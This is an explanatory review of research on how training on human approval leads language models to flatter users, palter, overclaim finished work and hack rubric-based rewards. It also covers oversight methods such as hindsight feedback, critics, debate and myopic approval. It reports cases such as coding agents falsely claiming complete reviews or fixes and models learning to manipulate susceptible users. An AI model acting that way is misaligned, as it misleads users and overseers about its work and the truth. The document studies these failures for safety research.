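Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied a simpler task, in which an assistant helps a customer shop. The customer wants a particular feature but sees only the prices. The assistant has a table of product features, which may be incomplete. Liang and colleagues varied the table's information about the cheapest of three products and recorded how often the assistant claimed that this product had the feature. They compared the language model Llama-3-8b before and after RLHF aimed at the customer's immediate satisfaction.

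| What the table said | Claimed the feature, before RLHF | Claimed the feature, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%, even though customers could learn much less about the product from the assistant's claims.

The title comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech produced without regard for whether it is true. To measure this, Liang and colleagues asked the model multiple-choice questions and took the probability it gave to a statement as its belief. They then calculated

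Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between these beliefs and what the model claimed. An honest model has an r near 1 and a systematic liar has an r near −1, so both have an index near 0. An index near 1 means that claims have little to do with beliefs. RLHF raised the index by about 0.29. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model hadn't become more confused about the truth but less committed to reporting it. An assistant that says "yes" whatever its table contains fits this description, and it needs no plan to fool anyone.

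Lang and colleagues' theory doesn't cover this kind of case because they assumed that what the evaluator sees depends on the state of the world and not directly on what the agent tells her. Here the assistant writes nearly all the information the customer can judge by, so it can make a good impression without hiding anything.

Some of the damage came from paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. An evaluator who checks only whether each sentence is true would miss it. Liang and colleagues estimated how much each kind of misleading language lowered the value customers got from their decisions. The loss associated with paltering rose from 0.49 before RLHF to 0.89 afterwards, while the loss from unsupported claims stayed about the same, at 0.58 and 0.53.

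The size of the effect depends heavily on the setting. In the shop, paltering became 57.8% more frequent. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios with different kinds of assistants, the four kinds of misleading language that Liang and colleagues counted rose by only 8% to 10%, and on political questions by 4% to 10%. A language model did the counting, and its labels matched the majority of human judges 70% to 90% of the time, but the judges barely agreed with one another, so the categories are unclear. Customers in the shop also had no chance to check a claim before rating the assistant, so a company that collected ratings after delivery would be training on a different signal.

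### Reports from newer agents

Both experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which are small and old by 2026 standards. Tests of newer systems show that misleading reports are still common, though the tests don't isolate the cause.

The Tara Research Team's *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) gave coding agents a set of files to review and compared each agent's final message with the record of what it had done. It tested eight leading commercial models and four open-weight ones. In 67.9% of runs, the agent didn't read every file. In 80.4% of those runs, its final message misleadingly claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. This rate ranged from 59% for the best model to 96% for the worst. Overall, about 55% of all runs ended with a misleading message.

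The team had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed them at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read everything. Agents covered more files when they were made to delegate work to subagents, but most of the remaining incomplete reviews were still misleading.

These rates fit what the theory predicts for training on partial views, but other explanations fit too. The agents may have lost track of which files they had read, or imitated the confident summaries that people write. Developers also train such models on a mixture of signals, including mechanical checks. To attribute the behaviour to preference training, researchers would have to compare the same model with and without that training, as Liang and colleagues did with their small model.

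*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) examined 339 false or unsupported claims from real use. Of these, 69.3% overstated how well the task had gone. In one case, a user asked an agent to repair the setup of a database that was reporting missing tables. The agent changed the code but falsely claimed to have solved the problem, which the user discovered only by checking. The study drew its cases from conversations in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted the error, so it leaves out false claims that nobody challenged and can't show how often such claims occur.

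Using another language model as the evaluator doesn't necessarily help. The same study cites evidence that such judges can rely on surface signs of completion, such as a confident closing message. If such a judge supplies the training reward, an agent can get a higher reward by improving its closing message than by finishing the work.

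## How training on approval produces agreement and flattery

An evaluator can fully understand two answers and still pick the worse one because it is more pleasing. For example, a user asks whether muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising, and adds that he thinks it does. One answer tells him he is basically right. The other explains that muscle can shrink but doesn't become fat. If evaluators tend to prefer the first answer, training will push the policy towards answers like it. This fault is usually called sycophancy, which means endorsing or flattering a user when accuracy or sound judgement calls for something else.

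### What evaluators reward

The evidence that preference data rewards sycophancy dates back to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2024). They first tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants judged an argument more favorably when the user claimed to like it and more harshly when the user claimed to dislike it. When a user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants sometimes switched to a wrong one, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When a user attributed a John Donne poem to Sylvia Plath, Claude 2 discussed it as Plath's, although it could name the real author when asked.

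All five assistants had learned partly from human feedback, but that doesn't show that the feedback was to blame. So the researchers examined 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's data on helpfulness. GPT-4 compared each pair of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then fitted a model of people's choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( Σ αᵢ φᵢ )

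Here φᵢ is 1 if answer A has more of feature i, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they have the same amount. The weight αᵢ measures how much feature i affects the choice, and σ turns the total into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry model. The fitted model predicted 71.3% of new choices correctly, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of a win, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also helped. No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, so the data contained a slight bias towards agreement alongside many other preferences. GPT-4 labelled the features, and if its labels missed some quality that often accompanies agreement, the estimated effect of agreement may include the effect of that quality.

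Sharma and colleagues also asked people to choose between a persuasive answer that confirmed a misconception and one that corrected it and explained why. They used 266 misconceptions and selected each persuasive answer from 4,096 attempts. People usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the false answer higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. When the correction came without an explanation, the model scored the false answer higher 95% of the time across all 266 misconceptions.

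The people in this test were not the users who had stated the misconceptions, and they couldn't look anything up. Some may have shared a misconception, and others may have been unable to tell which argument was sound. Some of the apparent preference for agreement in preference data may therefore come from the same weakness that Wen and colleagues found in hurried evaluators.

### How training enlarges a small bias

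Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when optimising a reward makes a policy more sycophantic. For a prompt that contains a false belief, let A be 1 if an answer endorses the belief and 0 if it doesn't. They start from the exact solution to KL-penalised training, which multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(βr) and rescales. The share of answers that endorse the belief then changes by

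new rate − old rate = Cov( A, e^(βr) ) / Z

Cov is the covariance over the starting model's answers, and Z is the average of e^(βr). Training increases sycophancy on that prompt exactly when the covariance is positive, which means that answers endorsing the belief have a higher average e^(βr) than the others.

If a model endorses a false belief 30% of the time, and the reward model gives each endorsement 1 extra point but otherwise scores all answers the same, then at β = 1 each endorsement gets a weight of e, or about 2.72. Out of 100 answers, the 30 endorsements count as about 82 and the other answers count as 70, so the endorsement rate rises to 82/152, or about 54%.

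| Optimisation strength β | Weight of an endorsement | Share of answers that endorse the belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting model) | 1 | 30% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 54% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 76% |
| 3 | 20.1 | 90% |

The evaluators' bias is the same in every row. Only the optimisation strength changes.

The effect also depends on the starting rate, p. For a yes-or-no property like this one, the covariance is proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest when the model endorses the belief half the time. A model that starts at 1% would reach only 3% at β = 1, which fits the conclusion of Shapira and colleagues that a model confident in its own knowledge hardly changes. That conclusion holds for moderate training, but the same bonus would take this model to 60% at β = 5.

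Choosing the best of n answers has a similar effect. If only agreement affects the reward, the reward model picks an endorsement whenever the starting model writes at least one. The chance of that is 1 − 0.7ⁿ, which is 51% for two answers and 76% for four.

Real rewards vary among agreeing answers and among correcting ones, but under weak optimisation only the average for each group matters. Whether the rate of agreement rises or falls then depends on the mean reward gap, which is the average reward of agreeing answers minus that of correcting ones. With a gap of 1 and β = 0.1, the rate rises by about 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.7, or two percentage points.

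Strong optimisation can reduce agreement even when agreeing answers score higher on average. Suppose every agreeing answer earns 1, nine in ten corrections earn 0, and the tenth, which is unusually good, earns 5. Corrections then average only 0.5. Weak optimisation (β = 0.1) raises the rate of agreement from 30% to 31%, but strong optimisation (β = 1) lowers it to 7% because it favours the rare excellent corrections. Similarly, if a few flattering answers score very high, strong optimisation could increase flattery even when flattering answers score lower on average, so developers who measure only averages may predict the wrong result.

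### From judgements to a tilted reward

The mean reward gap comes from the evaluators' choices. Shapira and colleagues show that only mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects him, can create it. They measure the evaluators' bias on a prompt by

B = average over mixed pairs of log( P / (1 − P) )

where P is the chance that evaluators prefer the agreeing answer. If their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and the data are unlimited, B is equal to the mean reward gap. The extra point in the worked case corresponds to evaluators who choose the agreeing answer 73% of the time.

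Sharma and colleagues found a much weaker bias. If people choose the agreeing answer 56% of the time, B is about 0.24, and the model that started at 30% would reach 35% at β = 1 and 59% at β = 5. This is only an illustration, since six points was the largest effect of any feature, but it shows how a preference too slight to notice in individual judgements could become the policy's usual behaviour.

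The gap B can be negative even when agreeing answers win most comparisons. For example, evaluators might choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine mixed pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth because the agreeing answer there is so bad. Agreeing answers would then win 54% of comparisons overall. But the log-odds are 0.41 and −4.60, so their weighted average, B, is about −0.09, and the reward model favours corrections on average.

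If the Bradley-Terry model doesn't fit the choices, B can have the wrong sign. Shapira and colleagues prove that B is still a reliable guide if it is large compared with the reward model's errors. When all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the predictions are off by two percentage points on average, B must exceed about 0.22.

B measures the preference for responses that agree with the user's stated view, so it can be positive for people on both sides of an argument. A reward model can therefore learn to reward agreement even from data that cover both sides equally.

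Shapira and colleagues suggest that an evaluator may prefer an agreeing answer because she finds it kinder or more supportive, even if she doesn't share the belief, or because she holds the same mistaken belief herself. The second reason should matter most when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. They therefore conjecture, but don't test, that training on users' own ratings produces more sycophancy than training on judgements from independent evaluators. InstructGPT's contractors mostly judged answers to other people's prompts, whereas users who click a thumbs-up button are rating answers to their own.

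### Charging for agreement

One remedy is to subtract a penalty λ from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from making the policy more sycophantic than the starting model:

λ = the larger of 0 and (1/β) × log( m₁ / m₀ )

Here m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over the starting model's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over its correcting answers. In the worked case, m₁/m₀ is e^β, so λ is 1 at every optimisation strength. The penalty then cancels the bonus, and the rate returns to 30%. If the reward already favours corrections, λ is 0 and training can reduce sycophancy as usual.

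The policy trained with the penalty is provably the closest in KL divergence to the policy that ordinary RLHF would produce, among all policies no more sycophantic than the starting model. The penalty moves probability between the two groups of answers but doesn't change the ranking within either group, so the policy still learns which corrections people find clear or helpful.

The guarantee is modest, because a model that endorsed the belief in 30% of answers before training still does so afterwards. A developer who wants less sycophancy could increase the penalty. In the worked case, a penalty of 3 at β = 1 would reduce the rate to about 5%.

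The calculation also assumes that developers can reliably detect agreement and know that the user's belief is false. If the user is right, the same penalty would punish a correct answer. Agreement is hard to detect when a policy hedges, or endorses a view by choosing which facts to mention. Shapira and colleagues warn that a policy may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes, which would make the detector another learned signal that can be over-optimised. Calculating a separate penalty for each prompt would also take too much computation, so they propose a single penalty that prevents sycophancy from increasing on average, though it could still rise on some prompts.

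Shapira and colleagues did not train a policy with their penalty. They cite Papadatos and Freedman, who in 2024 subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward and found less sycophancy in best-of-n sampling. Nobody has yet measured whether the minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of preference training than a cruder one.

### How often rewards favour agreement

They tested how often public reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions and added signs of a user's opinion, such as a suggested answer or a challenge to the model's first reply. For each prompt, they instructed a language model to write 64 answers that supported the user's view and 64 that put accuracy first. Three reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, then scored all 128 answers.

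The reward models gave corrections a higher average score than agreeing answers on most prompts, but agreeing answers scored higher on roughly 30% to 40%. This share was similar for all three models, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

Shapira and colleagues then tested whether the mean reward gap predicts how optimisation changes sycophancy. They split the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-n sampling to another model. As n grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the gap favoured agreement and fell on the rest. A version of that model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic overall than the original.

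Part of the gap may reflect style rather than agreement, because a model told to support the user probably also writes more warmly and hedges less, and the researchers didn't control for length or tone. Not every prompt contained a factual error; one asked for the model's favourite colour and suggested blue. The reward models were also small compared with commercial systems.

Sharma and colleagues got mixed results when they optimised against the reward model behind Claude 2, which could be because it favoured sycophancy in some cases and disfavoured it in others. Picking the best of up to 32 answers reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model became more inclined to flatter users' work and repeat their mistakes. Adding a request for truthful answers to the reward model's input made it consistently select less sycophantic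 answers. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began, which the theory of amplification can't explain.

### Sycophancy before preference training

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. The models first learned to predict text (pretraining), then to imitate example answers, and then learned from preferences through DPO or a related method. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 also had a final stage of training on verifiable rewards.

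Three tests measure how much a model agrees with or flatters its users. In the first, the model answers a question about mathematics or medicine, the user pushes back with increasingly elaborate objections, and the score is how often the model abandons a correct answer. The second measures how often the model sides with a user's opinion on politics, philosophy or language research, where 50% would be neutral. The third uses requests for personal advice and similar prompts, and counts answers that validate the user, avoid direct guidance or accept a doubtful premise.

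| Test | Model | After pretraining | After example answers | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons correct answers | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Sides with user's opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
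| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Flatters in advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average. In the other five, it left the score unchanged or lowered it. Flattery in advice generally rose most when the models learned from example answers, although more than half of its final level was already present after pretraining. The largest late increase, nearly 12 points for OLMo 3 on opinions, came during training on verifiable rewards, which doesn't reward approval.

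Yang and colleagues also looked for a pattern in each model's internal activity that distinguished sycophantic replies from others. In the training data for all three models, preferred answers showed more of this pattern than rejected ones, which fits the bias that Sharma and colleagues found. But the example answers showed it about as strongly, and the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many example answers as preference examples.

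This is good evidence that preference training isn't the only source of sycophancy, and probably wasn't the main one in these models. Human approval may still have contributed indirectly, because many of the example answers were written by leading commercial models that had gone through preference training, and a small model could pick up their habits by imitation. All three models studied were also small, and a company that optimises harder against its reward model could get a larger effect.

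Some of the disagreement about the origins of sycophancy comes from how researchers measure it. A model changes its answer only if the user's influence outweighs the model's confidence, so the rate of changed answers reflects both. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) separates them on multiple-choice questions. It measures confidence by the model's lead, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of the model's own answer to that of the suggested answer. It measures the user's influence by the push, which is how much a suggestion reduces that lead.

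For example, a model that gives its own answer a probability of 80% and the suggested one 10% has a lead of log 8, or about 2.1, so a push of 2.5 changes its answer. If further training shifts the probabilities to 97% and 1%, the lead is about 4.6. A push of 4 then leaves the answer unchanged, although the suggestion has more influence than before.

In 13 versions of models from five families, Yao and colleagues found two kinds of sycophancy with different origins. The first kind is giving weight to a claim in the prompt. Every pretrained model already did this, and gave the claim more weight if it came from a professor than from an unreliable source. The second kind is giving up an answer because the user objects. When a user objected without giving a reason, pretrained models mostly kept their answers, but every later version gave way more often than its pretrained original, even at equal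 confidence. When the objection named an alternative, most of the later versions dropped high-confidence answers about as readily as low-confidence ones.

That last result suggests compliance, because a model that treated the objection as evidence should be less likely to change its answer when it is more confident. The high rates that Yang and colleagues report for pretrained models don't necessarily conflict with this, since their simulated users supported their objections with arguments and citations.

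### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o is the best-known case of sycophancy in a product. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how it happened. The company trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and recent information.

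Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In the worked case, the weights of the signals in the mixture determine the bonus for agreement, so changing the weights can shift the response to a prompt towards agreement even if no individual signal has changed.

OpenAI's standard tests looked good before launch. The company also ran A/B tests, in which a small group of users tries the new version while others keep the old one, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and didn't name sycophancy as the problem. None of the launch checks tested for sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update based on the users' response, despite the testers' doubts, and later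 called this "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. According to OpenAI, the new version flattered people, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, the company could see a problem, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B tests were a poor safeguard because they relied on much the same measure as the new reward. If users like being agreed with, a model trained on their ratings will also do well in a test that counts those ratings. The testers, who had doubts, were instead judging whether the model behaved as it should.

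OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. It published no experiment that removed the thumbs-up signal and kept the other changes, so we can't tell from the episode how much of the sycophancy came from that signal. The episode does show that a developer can ask users what they think of a model and still release a flattering one. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the A/B results are good.

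### What flattery does to the people who like it

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a reason to doubt that users will notice bad advice and mark it down. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, they first compared 11 leading models with people and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often, including in cases that involved deception or breaking the law. This is a relative figure, so if people approved of 40 actions in a hundred, the models would approve of about 60.

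They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. Even one conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. The Decoder reports that participants still preferred the sycophantic models. Giving the model a neutral, machine-like tone or telling participants that an AI had written the reply made no difference.

According to the study's preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated the sycophantic model's answers as better, trusted the model more and said they were more likely to use it again. In an exploratory analysis, the model's answers were also less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view. This may be why participants became less willing to make amends.

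These results show why letting raters see more of the model's output wouldn't solve the problem. The participants could read everything the model wrote, but they didn't have the other person's account of the quarrel, and that person didn't get to rate the answer. A participant's thumbs-up would have reflected real satisfaction, but it would also have rewarded advice that made reconciliation less likely.

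The experiments measured what people said they were willing to do, so they don't show how many friendships suffered. A model that approves more often than people do is also sometimes right to approve. The experiments don't show how the models became sycophantic, but they support Shapira and colleagues' assumption that people tend to prefer agreement. They also suggest that a company that trains on its users' ratings will keep receiving ratings that favor agreement.

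### Flattering only some users

Training can also teach a policy to flatter only the users who reward flattery. The formula for the best policy applies to each prompt separately, so the policy can remain accurate with everyone else if the conversation contains enough information to distinguish the two groups.

In 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users and found that the models learned to manipulate those who were susceptible. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving acceptably with the others.

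Simulated users may be easier to read than real ones, so the experiment doesn't show that commercial models do this. But it exposes a weakness in tests that rely on averages. If a new version behaves badly with 2% of users and they enjoy it, its overall approval will rise slightly, and a tester who doesn't resemble those users will see nothing unusual.

### Comparing newer models

Models released since the first studies still change their answers when users disagree. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (Jittham, 2026), six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek judged whether 200 hotel reviews were genuine. When the user then claimed the opposite, the models reversed between 15% and 34% of their judgements. On average, they went from right to wrong in 19.4% of trials and from wrong to right in 6.1%.

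Those two figures imply a net loss of about 13 percentage points, but the reported drop in accuracy is only 6.3 points. Different first answers in the two conditions could account for the gap, but the paper doesn't explain it. The task was also very hard. DeepSeek-V3 began with an accuracy of 51.5%, about what guessing would achieve, and a model that is close to guessing has less basis for keeping its answer. The models Jittham tested, which include o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are also no longer the latest.

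These studies used different tests on different models, so none of them shows whether sycophancy has declined since the GPT-4o update. Reversed judgements about hotel reviews can't be compared with approval of a user's conduct in a quarrel. A fair comparison would give the same prompts to successive versions of a model.

Even then, a lower rate of changed answers could mislead. By Yao and colleagues' measure, a model can become more confident without giving the user's opinion any less weight, and it would still give in whenever it was unsure. A model can also look resistant because its first answers left little room for change. GPT-4.1 reversed the fewest judgements in Jittham's test, but it had called 92.5% of the reviews genuine before anyone objected.

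## Whether better judging removes the problem

Developers can fix flattery and overclaiming by helping evaluators judge better if policies learn these behaviours from evaluators' mistakes. But if the cause is that policies are trained to satisfy someone's judgement at all, better judging may only change what policies must do to impress evaluators.

The mathematics of sycophancy partly supports both views. Shapira and colleagues point out that optimisation amplifies a bias in the reward but doesn't create one, so an unbiased reward would leave nothing to amplify. But in the simplest case, the effect depends on the optimisation strength β multiplied by the extra reward for agreement. If better judging halves that extra reward, doubling β restores the full effect, and developers who trust their judges more have a reason to optimise harder.

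Better judging mainly brings people's judgements closer to what is good for them. It does less to improve a reward model's predictions of those judgements.

### Judging after the consequences

A customer who rates a shopping assistant at the end of a chat has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and the assistant supplies most of the information behind the guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose asking for the rating later. RLHS stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. The team, which also ran the shopping experiment in *Machine Bullshit*, distinguishes two ways of estimating U, the utility of what happens after the chat:

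foresight value = the average of U under the customer's beliefs after the chat

hindsight value = the average of U under a world model's predictions

An assistant can raise the foresight value by making the customer too optimistic. It can't raise the hindsight value this way if the world model, which simulates what happens next, isn't given the chat. The world model can make mistakes, but they don't depend on what the assistant said, so the assistant gains nothing by lying.

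In training, a simulated customer talks to the assistant and picks one of three products or none. The world model then provides information about the result, such as whether the product has the feature the customer needed. The evaluator sees this information before choosing between two such interactions. Llama-3.1-70B served as both the simulated evaluator and the world model, and it was much larger than the assistants it judged, which had 7 or 8 billion parameters.

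Liang and colleagues scored each purchase independently of how satisfied anyone was. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when the cheapest suitable product costs $800 scores 0.8.

When the simulated evaluator gave immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while the true score fell below zero. When it judged with hindsight instead, both rose. The team then recruited 200 people for ten shopping scenarios. Half used an assistant trained on immediate feedback and half used one trained with hindsight. Everyone rated the assistant from 1 to 5, then rated it again after buyers learned whether their product met the requirement.

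| Measure | Immediate feedback | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings hardly differ, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the better assistant.

This is good evidence that hindsight brings judgements closer to people's interests when the result is a fact someone can look up. Simulating the effects of career advice would be much harder, and Liang and colleagues accept that long chains of consequences may need a more adaptive kind of simulation. Hindsight training on shopping also did little to reduce sycophancy elsewhere. On one benchmark, the score fell only from 0.685 to 0.667.

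The assistant can still get a better rating by only seeming helpful when people learn too little afterward. A buyer who learns that his television has the right resolution doesn't learn that a cheaper one had it too. People in the study who bought nothing received no further information, so an assistant could have talked them out of a good purchase without lowering its second rating. Hindsight also can't settle the case of Bob, whom an AI system turned into a conspiracy theorist, because after the change he is happy with the outcome.

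### Giving the judge a critic

Evaluators can also get help before they decide. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model, CriticGPT, to point out errors in code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's programs, described them, and ranked several critiques of each altered program. The team used these rankings to train CriticGPT with RLHF. Because the contractors knew of at least one real bug in each program, they could tell whether a critique had found it.

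CriticGPT and ChatGPT started from the same checkpoint, so the critic had no large advantage in general ability over the model it criticised. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program, but they caught far fewer of the inserted bugs than CriticGPT did. On errors that ChatGPT had made by itself, contractors preferred the critic's comments to human ones 63% of the time. The critic also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that evaluators had rated "flawless".

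CriticGPT was also trained on human approval, so it could be rewarded for seeming thorough. Longer critiques included more real bugs but also more imaginary ones, which could lead a reviewer to mark down good code. Reviewers who worked with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

A critic narrows the gap between what evaluators approve and what works. A policy can still be rewarded for any fault that both the critic and the reviewer miss, and a critic built from the same model as the policy may share its blind spots.

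### Debate

In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a judge picks one. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) has each debater defend an assigned answer over several rounds, and swaps the order of the answers to check for bias. The conclusion in its title is hopeful, but as McAleese and colleagues note, early debate experiments mostly used multiple-choice questions about short stories that the judges hadn't read. Those judges lacked information, which is different from being less able than the debaters.

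*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested the second handicap, with weaker models judging stronger ones on code and logic problems that a program could check. It compared debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer unopposed. Debate helped only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. It made no difference in two pairings where the critic and the judge were about equally good. The judges in those pairings also checked far fewer claims once a critic had spoken, and treated its objections as evidence in themselves. A single critique brought most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable.

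People may use debates better than weaker models do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) measured what judges believed beforehand to separate the effect of the debate from what they already knew. Human judges improved after a debate, but after hearing a single advocate, their accuracy went from 51.25% to 48.75%. Among model judges weaker than the debaters, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.85% to 90.40% in one setting, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.26% to 78.95%. The fall could be due to chance (p = 0.068). Still, the two models began with almost the same accuracy, so a judge's initial accuracy doesn't determine whether debate will help it.

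*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces debate with cooperation. Two models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, work through their disagreement step by step, and a judge checks the result. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judges' results by 6.3% on average but reduced those of two stronger groups by 3.7% and 2.8%. The figures come from one pair of models, so they are only weak evidence that the best kind of help depends on how much weaker the judge is than the models.

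Debate narrows the same gap that a critic does, but it also gives the judge more persuasive text to assess. A policy can gain from a false claim that its opponent can't refute or that the judge doesn't check. When the models cooperate, a mistake they share may reach the judge without any objection.

### Model judges with rubrics

Developers often replace the human judge with a language model that applies a rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the idea to Constitutional AI, which uses one fixed set of principles for every task. A rubric can instead list what a good answer to a particular question should contain.

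*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits the judge's score J into three parts:

J = r_true + B + ε

Here r_true is the answer's real quality, ε is random error, and B is the combined effect of the judge's biases, such as favoring long answers, agreement, and answers that claim to be good. Averaging several scores reduces ε but leaves B unchanged. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the average of B instead of r_true.

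*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a case from work by Mahmoud and colleagues in which a judge with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts. Judges without the rubric preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts.

The rubrics gave 90.2% of their weight to things an answer should include, such as a particular fact about blood volume in pregnancy. During training, the share of these criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while performance fell on criteria about what to leave out. The model had learned to write longer answers with more claims. It could also satisfy a safety criterion by adding a stock sentence about consulting a doctor. The judges without the rubric have their own biases, so their verdict doesn't prove that the original answers were better.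 But the two verdicts can't both be right about overall quality.

A rubric can bring the reward closer to what developers meant to reward, because it specifies what should count. It doesn't help with anything the criteria leave out, and the model judge applying it adds its own mistakes. Policies have also learned to write long evaluations of their own work that fool the judge. Developers can add a criterion against this, but like a penalty for agreement, it works only against a trick they know about.

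*Rubric Dropout* (2026) tries a remedy that doesn't require finding the trick first. It removes a random part of each rubric at every training step, so the policy can't rely on the same criteria each time. Policies with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters trained this way scored up to 3% higher on a set of hard health questions and up to 7% higher on research questions, according to a stronger judge than the one used in training. Removing 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best. But if a judge scores long answers higher, it will presumably do so whichever criteria remain.

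### Rating actions before their results

A policy trained with any of these judges may still plan many steps ahead to get a high rating at the end. In 2014, Paul Christiano, who later led the 2017 experiments with robots and Atari games, proposed an "approval-directed" agent that would not plan this way. It would estimate how highly an overseer would rate each possible action after long thought, and take the action with the highest expected rating. It would have no reason to act now to make later ratings easier to win. If the overseer rated carelessly, the agent would do poor work but would not scheme against him.

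The overseer would have to express how much better one action is than another. Suppose the agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes the overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has one of 0.01, so the agent crosses. If the overseer rates a safe crossing 1, a detour 0.995 and a collapse 0, crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99 but the detour has one of 0.995, so the agent takes the detour.

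Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed a training method at Google DeepMind with a similar aim. MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Instead of the sum of present and future rewards, a MONA agent maximises only

immediate reward + approval

where approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer looks far ahead, but training never passes a later reward back to an earlier action. The approval must also not depend on what the action actually led to.

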